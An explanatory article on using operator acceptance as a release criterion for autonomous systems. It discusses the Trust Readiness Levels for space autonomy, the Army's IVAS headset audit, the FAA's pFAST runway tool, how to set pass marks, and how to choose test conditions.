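# Operator Acceptance as a Release Criterion for Autonomous Systems

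## Where the criterion comes from and what it asks

An autonomous system makes some decisions for itself, within limits that people have set. Organisations want evidence that such a system works before they use it in real operations. Some frameworks also require the people who will operate the system to accept and understand it. The strictest wording is in the Trust Readiness Levels (TrRLs), a nine-step scale for space systems that Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues set out in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022). At the top level, TrRL9, the system's performance must be "universally accepted and understood by the community of operators across multiple task conditions", including some conditions known to cause errors.

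Read literally, this is very demanding, because a single operator who will not accept the system, or cannot follow what it does, is enough to hold it at TrRL8. If an organisation made TrRL9 its release criterion, meaning a condition set in advance that a system must meet before it goes into use, every operator would have something close to a veto. Hobbs and colleagues do not propose this, and much of the difficulty in applying their top level comes from the gap between what they wrote and what is needed for a release decision.

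### Why the authors added trust to readiness

The scale has ten authors, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the National Reconnaissance Office, and two non-profit engineering organisations, the Aerospace Corporation and MITRE. They worked in a group on trusted autonomy that the US Space Force, NASA and the Reconnaissance Office had set up in 2019. The agencies wanted autonomy because signals to distant spacecraft take too long for remote control, and because the number of objects in orbit is growing faster than anyone can train controllers. Jones, Stafford and colleagues (2021) had already observed in *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* that the question of how to establish an autonomous system's trustworthiness was growing along with the agencies' interest in using such systems.

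The obvious tool was the technology readiness level (TRL), which NASA devised in the 1970s and expanded to nine levels in the 1990s. At TRL1, someone has observed and reported the basic principles. At TRL6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at TRL9, the finished system has succeeded in real missions. Engineers can track hardware's progress up this scale partly by its size, weight and power draw. Autonomy is harder to track this way because it produces decisions, whose quality depends on the incoming data and on a range of circumstances that nobody can list in full. Testing it in orbit is also expensive, and one collision can scatter debris that causes others.

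Those difficulties call for better tests but do not by themselves justify a measure of trust. The case for measuring trust rests on the transfer of authority from a person to software. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the older levels assume a human controller who brings values, ethics and context to the job. When part of the controller's authority passes to software, the controller's trustworthiness does not pass with it, so someone has to decide afresh whether to rely on the software. Hobbs and colleagues therefore made trust "an entire additional dimension" of the assessment.

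A scale for the human side already existed. The human readiness levels, a 2021 standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, begin with basic principles of human performance. Level 7 calls for tests in an operational environment with representative users, and level 9 for successful use by the intended users across the whole operating range, with monitoring of errors and accidents. These levels concern how well people and system perform together, so a system could reach level 9 even if its crew strongly disliked it.

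Readiness is also separate from how much autonomy a system has. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, grade spacecraft from level 0, where ground controllers decide everything except an automatic switch to safe mode, to level 5, where the spacecraft plans and runs its own mission and ground controllers check on it occasionally. A level 5 spacecraft that exists only on paper has a readiness of 1.

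### The nine levels

Hobbs and colleagues based the trust scale on how well a system performs and whether people can understand it, both of which automation research had linked to trust. They use "understandable" for what specialists call transparency, and explain it as "traceable and logical".

The worked example is a hypothetical docking in which a neural network steers a chaser spacecraft to a target and joins the two. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from training, in this case by trial and reward. Neil Armstrong flew the first docking by hand in 1966, and two Soviet craft docked automatically the following year. The new element is a controller whose actions nobody can explain simply by reading its code.

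| Level | Who judges | Setting and conditions | In the docking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrRL1 | Designer | Concept only | The approach to control seems reasonable to the designer |
| TrRL2 | Designer | Performance of the task | Simulated performance matches the designer's expectations |
| TrRL3 | Tester | Performance of the task | Performance is acceptable in simulated tests |
| TrRL4 | Tester | Several task conditions, including some that could cause errors | A tester finds performance acceptable across several conditions |
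| TrRL5 | An operator | Simulated environment | An operator finds it acceptable on a ground-based stand-in for the spacecraft |
| TrRL6 | An operator | Relevant environment | Operators find it acceptable on the flight hardware |
| TrRL7 | An operator | Operational environment | It is acceptable for a set of pre-planned tasks in orbit |
| TrRL8 | An operator | Several task conditions, including some known to cause errors | An operator finds it acceptable from many starting positions, and in other tasks such as inspection and formation flying |
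| TrRL9 | The community of operators | Several task conditions, including some known to cause errors | Operators universally accept it and ask to use it |

Judgement passes from the designer to the tester and then to the operator, while the setting moves from simulation towards orbit. The range of conditions widens at TrRL4, narrows at TrRL5, when an operator first uses a simulator, and widens again at TrRL8. A tester at TrRL4 must see conditions that could cause errors, whereas an operator at TrRL8 must see conditions known to cause them, so someone must have found out by then how the system fails.

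The step from TrRL8 to TrRL9 is the largest on the scale, although only who judges the performance changes. The definitions of TrRL5 to TrRL8 refer to "an operator", while TrRL9 refers to all operators, with no level in between for ten operators or for most of them. Up to TrRL8, performance has to be acceptable and understandable to someone, whereas at TrRL9 the operators must actually have accepted and understood it.

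The docking example is looser than the definitions it illustrates. The definitions require understanding from TrRL2 upwards, but none of the example's nine entries mentions it. At TrRL9 the example adds that operators request the system, which is not in the definition. Such requests could be useful evidence, since a request commits an operator to more than a polite rating does. But a controller might well request the network because it saves fuel, without knowing why it chose a particular path.

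It is also unclear whether TrRL5 requires evaluation by operators. Hobbs and colleagues write that a system needs direct evaluation with operators to move beyond TrRL5, but their definition of TrRL5 already has an operator as judge. The definition is probably the safer guide, so a programme that has shown its system only to designers and testers has reached TrRL4.

### The terms

An *operator* is a person who directs, supervises or works with the system in its real task, as opposed to its designer, tester or buyer. In the docking case, this is the ground controller who picks an approach plan and watches it being carried out. The *operator community* is all the operators whose acceptance the criterion requires, across sites, shifts and levels of experience. It includes the night shift at a second ground station as well as the few controllers who came to the trials. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish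 operators from other groups who also have to trust a space system: its proponents, its engineers and testers, and the consumers who want its results.

*Acceptance* is an operator's judgement that the system is fit to use in the task, shown in ratings, statements or use. A controller who reports after a trial that the network is fit to dock with this target has accepted the network. Acceptance is universal when every member of the community accepts the system. An operator who withholds acceptance is a *dissenter*.

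*Trust* is an operator's willingness to rely on the system when it could fail. The same controller shows trust by not using the override as the chaser covers the last few metres. Acceptance and trust usually occur together, but a controller may judge the network fit for use and still want a colleague to watch every approach. *Understanding* is the ability to follow why the system acts as it does and predict what it will do. A controller has some understanding if they can predict that the chaser will back away when glare blinds its camera.

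*Trustworthiness* is the system's real competence for the authority it has been given, whatever anyone thinks of it. If the network would strike the target once in every fifty approaches, that rate stays the same however much the operators like the system. *Release* is the decision to let a system into real operations, in full or within limits. Permission to dock with one cooperative target in good light, for example, is a limited release.

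The scale's name is a little misleading given these definitions. Hobbs and colleagues define trust much as above, as a willingness to be vulnerable, but the levels of their scale record only whether people find performance acceptable and understandable. A TrRL is therefore direct evidence of acceptance and understanding, and trust has to be inferred from it.

### Trust plotted against readiness

The TrRLs form one axis of a chart, and a nine-level scale of autonomy readiness forms the other. Each readiness level covers how far tests have shown the system to be correct, how realistic its setting is, how complete the software is, and how well the developers have worked out its interaction with operators. High trust with low readiness is over-confidence, and the reverse is under-confidence.

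*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (Dickinson, Grouchy and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequences of over-confidence and under-confidence. Over-confidence puts immature technology in charge of tasks on which a mission depends, and raises the risk of failure. Under-confidence leaves a mature system unused because nobody will take the risk of using it, which mostly wastes money. In the docking case, a control room is over-confident if it hands the final approach to the network after a few good simulator runs, and under-confident if it still docks by hand after the network has passed every stress test and flown repeatedly.

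In a release decision, a high TrRL is reassuring only alongside a high readiness level, because readiness is the chart's proxy for trustworthiness. Unanimous operator acceptance alone is equally consistent with the over-confident corner, where readiness is low, and the good corner, where both levels are high.

The axes are less independent than Hobbs and colleagues suggest when they call them orthogonal. Level 8 of the readiness scale already includes tests of whether operations teams understand the system well enough to direct it, so operators' understanding counts on both axes. TrRL7 requires a system that runs in an operational environment. A laboratory prototype can reach that level only if somebody flies it early, which is the mistake the over-confident corner is supposed to expose.

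### What the scale leaves open

The scale has no questionnaire or other measuring instrument, no sample size, no pass mark and no rule for dissent. Suppose a programme has forty controllers at three sites. Thirty-seven accept the docking network, two accept it only in good light, and one has never used it. The scale provides no way to decide whether TrRL9 has been reached, or whether the controller who has never used the network counts as a dissenter.

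The paper's own literature review gives reason to expect such splits. According to the review, "human trust in automation is not universal". In the studies it cites, trust varies with personality, age, workload and past experience, and people who are expert in a task, as operators are, may trust its automation less. The paper does not try to reconcile this with a top level that leaves no room for variation.

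The scale also does not set the level required for release. A readiness level describes a system's current state, and someone else has to decide whether that is sufficient. However, the order of the levels limits the choice. An operator can judge the system in operations only after someone has allowed it to operate, so TrRL7 and the levels above it come after a first, limited release. TrRL9 could be a sensible condition for full release, but requiring it before any use would be circular. The TrRLs do not include a deployment decision, whereas one of the other scales that Hobbs and colleagues summarise in their appendix does. At level 8 of that scale, which is for machine learning, a panel representing all the stakeholders rules for or against deployment.

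Other frameworks fill some of the gaps. *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy*, by the Aerospace Corporation and JPL, includes a way to estimate how much trust a mission requires, based on its criticality and stakeholders. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), on military AI, names kinds of evidence, such as field exercises in which operators use the system correctly and surveys of whether they know its accuracy rates and limits. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), on AI agents that analyse satellite images in emergencies, sets stages and measures but leaves the operational user to choose the numerical thresholds.

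### Use of the scale since 2022

Hobbs and colleagues called their definitions "a starting point" and asked for reports of their use, "whether successful or problematic". There is still demand for something like them. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues call trust "a critical acceptance criterion" for military autonomy in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*. But there are few published attempts to place a real system on the scale, and none tests the top level as worded.

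The closest match to the docking example is a programme that the scale's lead author ran at the Air Force Research Laboratory. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes neural network controllers that steer inspection satellites, a safety filter that checks each command and changes the unsafe ones, and a prototype screen that shows the operator when and why the filter intervened. The programme had much more evidence about performance than about operator acceptance. The team tested the controllers and the filter on drones flying as if they were satellites, and reported that the combined system exceeded expectations. It did not assign the system a TrRL, writing that more research was needed to learn where the technology lies on the scale, and it had yet to run a study with experienced spacecraft operators.

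Dickinson and colleagues, from the company MDA Space, JPL, NASA's Johnson Space Center and elsewhere, went further and assigned levels to the phases of a planned mission. They reproduce the nine TrRLs verbatim. In the mission, a robotic arm on a lunar lander is to dig soil and handle containers of it, first under remote control and later by itself. Ground testing counts as TrRL4, autonomy under human supervision as TrRL5 to TrRL6, and full autonomy in a single environment as TrRL7 to TrRL8.

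The arm moves from one phase to the next, though, after a set number of trials, whose results the team compares with those of the previous phase. The minimum is ten for most tasks, which the team justifies by the low stakes of the demonstration. Assuming an error of 0.1% in locating the arm or camera, they calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% after ten trials and 0.06% after a thousand. The plan includes no operator ratings. The team expects confidence to grow as successful runs accumulate, which is plausible but still an assumption. Stakeholders have their say beforehand, when they agree how much risk to tolerate. A system then reaches TrRL9 when it is "certified for a multitude of environments", a definition that no longer mentions the community of operators.

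As far as the published record shows, nobody has revised the levels since 2022 or reported a system at TrRL9. At least one newer scale grades something else. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, has six levels that rank how well the evidence supports a claim that a system is trustworthy. Each rating applies to one task and one operating domain.

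## Deciding who must accept the system and how much acceptance is enough

Before the first trial, an organisation that wants operators' acceptance to count in a release decision has to settle whose acceptance counts, for which function of the system, and what level is a pass. Of the forty docking controllers described earlier, 37 accept the network, two accept it only in good light, and one has never used it. The network fails if all forty must accept it in any light, but passes with 92.5% if nine in ten must. If the rule covers only docking in good light, and only controllers who have used the network, all 39 accept it. A manager who picks the rule after seeing these results can therefore pick one that gives the verdict that best suits the schedule.

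Two American programmes went wrong at this step. The US Army surveyed soldiers about a headset for years without deciding what results would be good enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had good ratings for an air traffic control tool from one airport but could not install it at others as planned.

### A headset with no pass mark

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a pair of augmented-reality goggles that laid maps, sensor images and other information over a soldier's view. The soldier made every decision, so the system was not autonomous. It is still a clear case of a missing pass mark, because the project's stated goal was to tie its success directly to user acceptance. Engineers changed the design in response to soldiers' reactions to each version, and each round ended in a large field trial called a "Soldier Touch Point".

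For its *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022), the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed soldiers' answers to 56 survey questions from the fourth Touch Point, in April 2021. The questions covered communications, lethality, mobility, protection, situational awareness and survivability. The public version redacts the percentages but describes the results as a mixture of positive and negative. The auditors' main finding was that the Army had set no minimum, meaning it had no "percentage or other measurement of user acceptance" with which to decide whether the headset was acceptable.

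Mixed survey results could therefore lead to further changes but could not cause the headset to fail. Programme officials told the auditors they were very confident that the fifth Touch Point would show most of the problems solved and higher acceptance. A programme with no acceptance threshold can make the same prediction after every trial.

Officials also disagreed about what acceptance was. Army Futures Command took it to mean performance, "a Soldier doing their job better and quicker using IVAS". The audit's glossary defines it as a measure of users' attitude, including how useful and easy to use they find the system. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions, because a soldier may work faster in the goggles and still dislike them. The deputy programme manager said that the product description contained the acceptance requirements, but the auditors found no measurement of acceptance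 there.

The auditors recommended that the Army require every programme to define suitable measures of user acceptance. They also recommended that the office in charge of IVAS define clear levels of acceptance before the fifth Touch Point, and that the Assistant Secretary of the Army responsible for acquisition, who would decide on production, then check that the headset had reached those levels. Otherwise, they warned, the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

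The Assistant Secretary called that figure misleading because it was the ceiling of a ten-year contract and included possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. It was indeed far too high as a forecast of the loss. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates the programme at $1.8 billion, about a twelfth of the ceiling.

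### The Army's objections

The Assistant Secretary's other objections would apply to almost any organisation that has to set such a number. Soldiers were at first slow to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and motor transport in place of horses, so a strict acceptance test might have kept out equipment that armies came to depend on. Acceptance also varies with fatigue, weather, bias and familiarity with the old equipment, so the Assistant Secretary considered it unsuitable for objective measurement. The Assistant Secretary also argued that soldiers' opinions should guide design trade-offs but not be the key factor in a production decision. Finally, a uniform Army-wide measure could make it harder to tailor each programme.

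The last objection rests on a misreading of the proposal. The DoD Office of Inspector General replied that it wanted a policy requiring every programme to set acceptance levels, with each programme choosing its own. The historical examples are stronger objections, but they mostly concern timing. If soldiers warm to a device after months of use, the Army should measure acceptance then, and it still needs to know what level it is looking for. Fatigue and bad weather are part of a soldier's job, so a dislike that appears only when soldiers are tired and wet is useful information. Bias towards familiar equipment is harder to deal with, and is a reason to record each soldier's experience with the old and new devices.

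The Assistant Secretary was right that acceptance should not decide production by itself, but a programme can still make a minimum level of acceptance one of several requirements. For example, it can require both that soldiers accept a headset and that they shoot at least as well with it as without it.

All three recommendations were unresolved when the audit came out. The Assistant Secretary had agreed to check that IVAS met its acceptance measures, but only to "explain" those measures, not to define them, so there was nothing to check the headset against.

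### How the programme ended

Performance evidence soon supported the complaints. According to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, the Pentagon's testing office found in 2022 that soldiers hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, with version 1.0 than with their existing equipment. Wearers reported headaches, motion sickness, and strained eyes and necks.

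The Army made nearly 10,000 headsets of versions 1.0 and 1.1, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that all of them are obsolete and will stay in storage. Soldiers gave negative feedback on version 1.0 in operational testing, and the Army never operationally tested version 1.1. Version 1.2 was due for an operational assessment in April 2025, but the Army cancelled it and gave up plans to test, produce or field any version, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's testing office. The contract also passed from Microsoft to Anduril, a defence technology company, in April 2025.

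GAO gives the programme full marks on its scorecard for collecting feedback at the start and end of both efforts it assessed. But it criticises the programme for failing to work that feedback adequately into the design, so that poor vision in low light and the weight on the helmet were still problems in version 1.2. The Army disagrees in part. A spokesperson told Task & Purpose that version 1.2 had improved low-light performance and reliability sufficiently, but cost too much to produce at scale.

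Army officials also said they had decided not to field the first 10,000 headsets because of soldiers' feedback and the headsets' reliability, which was "not acceptable". The operators' judgement therefore helped block release, but only after the Army had bought the headsets. With a pass mark, the Army could have reached the same verdict before production.

It might not have done so. Malone (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone, Assistant Inspector General for Audit*, told a House hearing that the Army's rapidly changing requirements had pushed IVAS towards immature technologies, which led to redesigns, delays and higher costs. A pass mark does not improve the hardware, and officials under pressure to buy can set it low or waive it. But somebody has to sign a waiver, and after the poor reception of version 1.0, that person would have had to explain why the Army should keep buying headsets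 that had failed its own test.

Anduril is now developing a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) noted that the company has advertised the benefit of 260,000 hours of soldier input from IVAS. Soldiers are also trying out surrogate headsets, and a photograph in DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) shows a soldier of the 10th Mountain Division using one in a test in Louisiana. GAO approves of the plan to collect feedback continuously from brigades, but its account of that plan mentions no minimum level of acceptance. If there is none, the Army could again collect a lot of feedback without knowing what would count as a pass.

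### Good ratings from one airport

The passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) was closer to autonomy. It advised the controllers who guide traffic into a large airport on which runway each arriving aircraft should use and in what order the aircraft should land. Controllers could ignore this advice, so pFAST was a decision aid.

In a field trial at Dallas/Fort Worth, five to seven controllers used pFAST in each of 26 traffic periods. They gave 166 ratings, averaging 7.8 on a ten-point scale where higher scores mean greater acceptance. Ratings from the east and west sides of the airport differed significantly.

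These results are good, but they don't show how widely controllers accepted the system. The 166 ratings, about six per traffic period, could include many from the same controller. An average can also hide outright rejection. If twenty of the ratings had been 2, the other 146 would have needed to average only about 8.6 to give the same result. The gap between east and west also shows that opinions differed even within one airport.

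The FAA planned to install pFAST at six facilities under Free Flight Phase 1, a programme of new air traffic management tools estimated to cost $838 million, but stopped work on the tool in September 2001. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Free Flight Phase 1 Technologies* (2001) attributed this to the difficulty of adapting pFAST to each site and to the FAA and NASA's misjudgement of how mature it was. Developers had written the software specifically for the airspace around Dallas/Fort Worth, and the prototype could not easily handle other airports' runway layouts, restrictions and local procedures. The code for pFAST and a companion tool doubled to almost 1.7 million lines in eighteen months, not counting customisation for each site.

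A third explanation concerns the controllers who helped develop the tool. Meyer, an FAA controller and analyst with more than twenty years in the field, gives it in *Controller Acceptance of New Air Traffic Control (ATC) Automation*, a personal account from about 2002. A small "cadre" had worked closely on the prototype, and some people told Meyer that these controllers had effectively designed its display. They knew how the algorithms worked and were eager for the benefits, but their colleagues did not accept the result.

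Meyer guesses that the reason was how the suggested runway was displayed. Many people in air traffic control believed that separate lists drew a controller's eyes away from the traffic, so the natural place for the suggestion was the small block of text beside each aircraft on the radar screen. But controllers normally choose the runway themselves, and a runway that appeared there looked like a decision already made. They could follow or overrule it without learning what had gone into it.

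The best-supported explanation is that the software was site-specific. It comes from auditors who had studied the programme's costs and schedule, and it accounts for both the good ratings and the later failure, because the Dallas/Fort Worth controllers were rating a tool made for their own airspace. Immaturity is partly the same problem, since software meant for six airports is unfinished if it works at only one.

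The evidence about the cadre is much weaker. Meyer had not used pFAST, heard about the cadre's role from others, and presents the account of the display's design as speculation. Still, the account adds a possible cause to the audit's two technical ones, since controllers could have resented the way the tool presented its advice even if it had fitted their airport perfectly. Meyer also reports that the decision to stop work was based at least partly on what controllers had said.

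Meyer does not say whether cadre members also gave the ratings at Dallas/Fort Worth. If they did, the average of 7.8 mainly reflects the opinions of the tool's co-designers.

### Choosing the function and the people

The pFAST case suggests that "Do you accept it?" was too broad a question. Controllers in Southern California found that the tool would not assign runways properly for Los Angeles arrivals without large changes to its algorithms. But they found some of its traffic information useful, and had that information put on separate screens without the automated decision. The FAA's fallback plan kept the runway assignments, dropped the landing order and moved the advice to a monitor beside the main display. Controllers could evidently want one part of the tool and reject another. Operators of the docking network should likewise be asked separately about docking, inspection and formation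 flying, because if they were asked a single question, they might accept the whole system out of enthusiasm for one function.

Whether operators must accept the system at one site or at all of them depends on how many sites the release covers. Good ratings from Dallas/Fort Worth could support a release at Dallas/Fort Worth. For a release at six airports, the FAA needed either acceptance at each one or good reason to think the others were similar, and the auditors' description of local runways and procedures suggests they were not. Trials at every site are expensive. A cheaper plan is to begin with the sites that differ most from the one where the developers worked, since problems are most likely there. A criterion can also require separate acceptance within a single site. Given the split at Dallas/Fort Worth, a careful criterion would have required the east and west sides to pass separately.

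Another choice is whether to measure acceptance among volunteers or among all operators. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General gave the FAA credit for forming teams of controllers to test the new tools and help foster acceptance of them. This is a sensible way to introduce a tool, but testing and promoting it conflict once acceptance becomes a release criterion, because controllers assigned to win over their colleagues are a poor guide to whether those colleagues accept the tool. Relying on volunteers creates a milder form of the same problem, since they probably like new technology more than operators who don't volunteer.

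Developers still need a cadre, because somebody has to learn the system well enough to improve it. The solution is to involve its members in design but base the release decision on other people's verdicts. An organisation with forty docking controllers can ask all of them, including the reluctant ones. The Army planned to buy 121,500 headsets and could not have asked every user, so it would have had to choose a sample carefully.

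The hardest choice is between the people who do the job now and those who will do it later. Experienced operators compare a new system with the one they know, and that comparison depends heavily on habit. Another FAA tool, the Traffic Management Advisor, told controllers how long to delay each aircraft so that arrivals came in an even flow. Meyer observed that facilities already used to spacing aircraft by time accepted the tool readily, while resistance came from facilities that spaced aircraft by distance, where using it meant working in a new way. On this evidence, acceptance at the facilities that resisted might rise with practice, or as new staff arrive who never learned the old method.

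The Army's argument about machine guns and horses relies on the same idea, and it is easy to abuse. A programme that is allowed to appeal to what future operators will accept can dismiss every complaint from current operators, who will have to use the system when it is released. A fairer rule is to give current operators a fixed amount of training and use, then ask whether they accept the system and treat their answer as final. Meyer suggests introducing a new working method separately from the tool that depends on it, so that operators do not blame the tool for the change. Los Angeles Center trained a group of controllers on simulators first, and early feedback on the Traffic Management Advisor was very positive.

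### How high to set the pass mark

TrRL9 requires everyone to accept the system. Some systems need nearly that much acceptance for a practical reason that has little to do with danger. The benefits of the FAA's new tools depended on almost universal use, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, yet using them was optional, and the controllers' union contract gave its members something close to a veto. A planned landing order is of little use if a third of the controllers ignore it. A tool that helps each operator separately can still work when many more operators refuse it, because each one who refuses loses only their own benefit.

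Most people would expect the required level of acceptance to rise with the stakes as well. Dickinson and colleagues reasoned this way about the number of trials for their lunar arm. The case is strong where operators supervise a dangerous system, because a controller who cannot follow the docking network, or who distrusts it and overrides it at the wrong moment, makes the whole shift less safe.

However, a higher acceptance threshold does not make the system safer. Requiring unanimity also gives managers a motive to pressure the last few dissenters, who may have noticed a real problem. As the stakes rise, the organisation should first demand more evidence of performance and understanding. It should also raise the threshold when safety depends on every operator's cooperation.

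Stakes can also grow after release. The FAA saw no need to certify its new controller tools because it regarded them as advisory. The auditors warned that the distinction between advisory and critical tools would probably blur as controllers came to depend on the tools to keep aircraft apart. The pass mark should reflect how operators are likely to use the system after a year as well as how its designers describe it at the start.

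American defence programmes often set two values for a requirement, a threshold (the minimum acceptable) and an objective (the level they hope to reach). The DoD Office of Inspector General suggested setting both for user acceptance. Making universal acceptance the objective and a lower figure the threshold for release would keep the ambition of TrRL9 without giving every operator a veto.

A written criterion for the docking network might cover every controller on the roster on a given date, after twenty simulated approaches each, and apply only to docking with a cooperative target in good light. At least nine in ten controllers at each site would have to accept the network, and anyone who had not used it would count as not accepting it. Controllers at a site that fell short would continue docking by hand.

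Of the forty controllers described above, 39 (97.5%) accept the network for that task. Suppose the one who has never used it works at a site with eight controllers. Acceptance at that site is only 87.5%, so the site fails. This is easy to fix, since the controller can complete the twenty approaches and then give an opinion. If the criterion were based only on the overall percentage, the network would pass even though one controller on the roster had never used it.

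### What the US Defense Department requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. It took effect in December 2024, more than two years after the IVAS audit, and explicitly includes operators in the evaluation. Testers must assess how far users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. They must also assess usability, the quality of the instructions, whether there is confidence between user and system, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission.

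In the terms used here, this is mostly a test of understanding, with some attention to trust. Acceptance is not a separate item, though the questions about confidence and usability come close to it. The manual sets no minimum level for any of these, so a tester could meet the requirement to evaluate them by reporting that half the users could not predict the system's actions. It tells testers to define criteria for whether a test is adequate, but its examples concern the data, such as how far the test data differ from the training data, and not the number or variety of operators. The manual refers testers to a broader instruction for general planning, and a programme can set a pass mark for acceptance in its own test strategy.

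The manual is also limited mostly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The docking network that Hobbs and colleagues used to illustrate their scale was trained by reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and reward, so it would fall outside these rules.

### Users without a boundary

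All these choices assume that someone can list the operators. An air traffic facility has a roster, and the Army knows which units will receive a headset. There is no such list for the personal AI agents that companies released to millions of people in 2026. Anyone can sign up, for almost any purpose, and the same person is often the operator, the buyer and the user of the results.

If the developer defines the community as the agent's current users, universal acceptance becomes almost automatic, because people who dislike the agent stop using it and are no longer counted. The remaining users look more and more satisfied, even if half of those who tried the agent have left. If the community includes everyone who might use the agent, universal acceptance can't be confirmed, because nobody can ask them all. Neither definition includes people who receive the agent's emails without having chosen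 to use it.

A developer can still set a criterion for a clearly defined group, such as the employees of one company or the first ten thousand people in a limited release. The developer would have to list the members at the start and keep everyone on the list, counting those who give up on the agent as dissenters unless they left for an unrelated reason. The result would hold for that group and the tasks its members tried, but it would be weak evidence of whether the next million users would accept the agent.

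## Choosing the conditions in which operators judge the system

The draft criterion for the docking network required a verdict from each controller after twenty simulated approaches. If all twenty started from the same distance, in good light and with nothing broken, forty acceptances would show only that the controllers accepted the system for easy dockings. Operators can judge only what they have seen, so whoever picks the conditions strongly influences the result. For instance, the runway tool pFAST had trouble when thunderstorms forced aircraft onto new routes, and a controller who had used it only on clear days could not have known about this problem.

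Hobbs and colleagues write that operators must observe a system "in a wide range of contexts" before it can reach TrRL9. They do not list the contexts or say how many are enough. The error-causing conditions that TrRL9 requires are off-nominal, meaning outside normal operation. Most operators in a trial will never encounter one unless someone deliberately plans for it.

### The chance of seeing a rare error

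Suppose a system makes a serious error once in 500 operating hours on average, and twelve operators each work with it for 40 hours, all at separate times. If errors occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance that a given operator sees none is e^(−40/500), or about 92%. The chance that nobody sees an error in the full 480 hours is e^(−480/500), or about 38%.

All twelve operators could therefore accept the system in good faith because none of them had seen its worst fault. There is also about a 38% chance that exactly one of them sees it. That person may then be the only dissenter, and colleagues may dismiss the complaint as an oddity even though it comes from the best-informed member of the group. If the twelve had watched the same 40 hours together, the chance that nobody saw an error would rise to 92%.

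Extending the trial helps slowly. An operator needs about 1,500 hours, most of a working year, for a 95% chance of seeing one error.

Errors rarely occur at a constant rate, so the conditions of a trial can matter far more than its length. Suppose a system averages one error in 500 operating hours, but its errors happen only in storms, which fill 5% of those hours. The rate in storms is then one error in 25 hours. An operator who spends a 40-hour trial in simulated storms has an 80% chance of seeing an error, while one who spends it in clear weather has no chance.

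### Building the set of conditions

A planner can start by listing the factors that might affect how well the system performs or how hard the operator works. For an automated air traffic system, the list might have three levels of traffic, three kinds of weather (clear, storms building, storms fading), four fault states (no fault, a failed data link, a wrong wind forecast, a conflict detected late) and two levels of workload. Crossing them gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 combinations. At half an hour each, they would take 36 of an operator's 40 hours.

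Twelve well-chosen runs, six hours in total, are enough to cover every pair of levels, such as heavy traffic with a failed data link. They can miss a problem that arises only when three conditions occur together, so the planner should add by hand the three-way combinations that engineers and operators fear most.

The next step is to add conditions known to cause errors. Test logs and incident reports supply some of these. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to find others before testing starts. The analyst marks every point at which the system and the operator exchange information, and asks what could go wrong there. For example, the output might be wrong, change too often, or get worse when the input is near the edge of what the designers planned for.

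Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary AI tool that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. Their analysis finds that the recommended order might keep changing and that the controller might not understand a recommendation. It traces the second problem to unusual data and to a tool that reacts to tiny changes in its input, both of which testers can stage. The paper only illustrates the method, so it is unclear whether the method finds more failures than experienced engineers would find without it.

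Fast simulation can also find failures. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator that can vary traffic density, weather and the angles at which aircraft converge. It runs a single sector of airspace at about fifty times real speed, so an AI agent could work through 500 hours of traffic in about ten hours. Operators can't work at that speed, so engineers can let the agent run alone until it fails, then show operators the failures at normal speed.

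The planner has to work out which conditions a simulator can reproduce. Traffic, radar displays and many faults are fairly easy to simulate, while fear and long-term fatigue are hard. Hobbs and colleagues point out that nobody can fully recreate space on the ground, which is one reason to mix live and simulated spacecraft in the same test. If an important condition can't be simulated, the planner should list it as untested, and nobody should read the operators' acceptance as covering it.

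### Sampling conditions for a nuclear control room

Nuclear regulators have had to turn this kind of planning into rules. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), better known as NUREG-0711, sets out how staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should review the human side of a plant's design. Before a control room design can pass, the company has to show, usually in a full simulator, that crew, screens, procedures and automation can run the plant safely together.

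The NRC expects the company to sample conditions along three dimensions:

- **The state of the plant.** The sample includes start-up and shutdown, failed sensors and displays, and accidents.
- **The crew's tasks.** Some of these follow a written procedure and others don't. In one example, a tube bursts in a steam generator while the radiation monitors that would reveal it are out of order, and the crew has to work out the cause from slight changes in pressure and water level.
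- **Situations that make people err.** These include overload, a sudden rush after a quiet spell, fatigue, noise and poor lighting. The company should also set traps that induce mistakes, to see whether the crew can recover.

The company then combines these into scenarios. It must not fill the set with scenarios that it expects to go well, that are easy to run, or that resemble textbook accidents. Acceptance trials should follow the same rule, because sponsors who want a system released have a motive to choose easy conditions.

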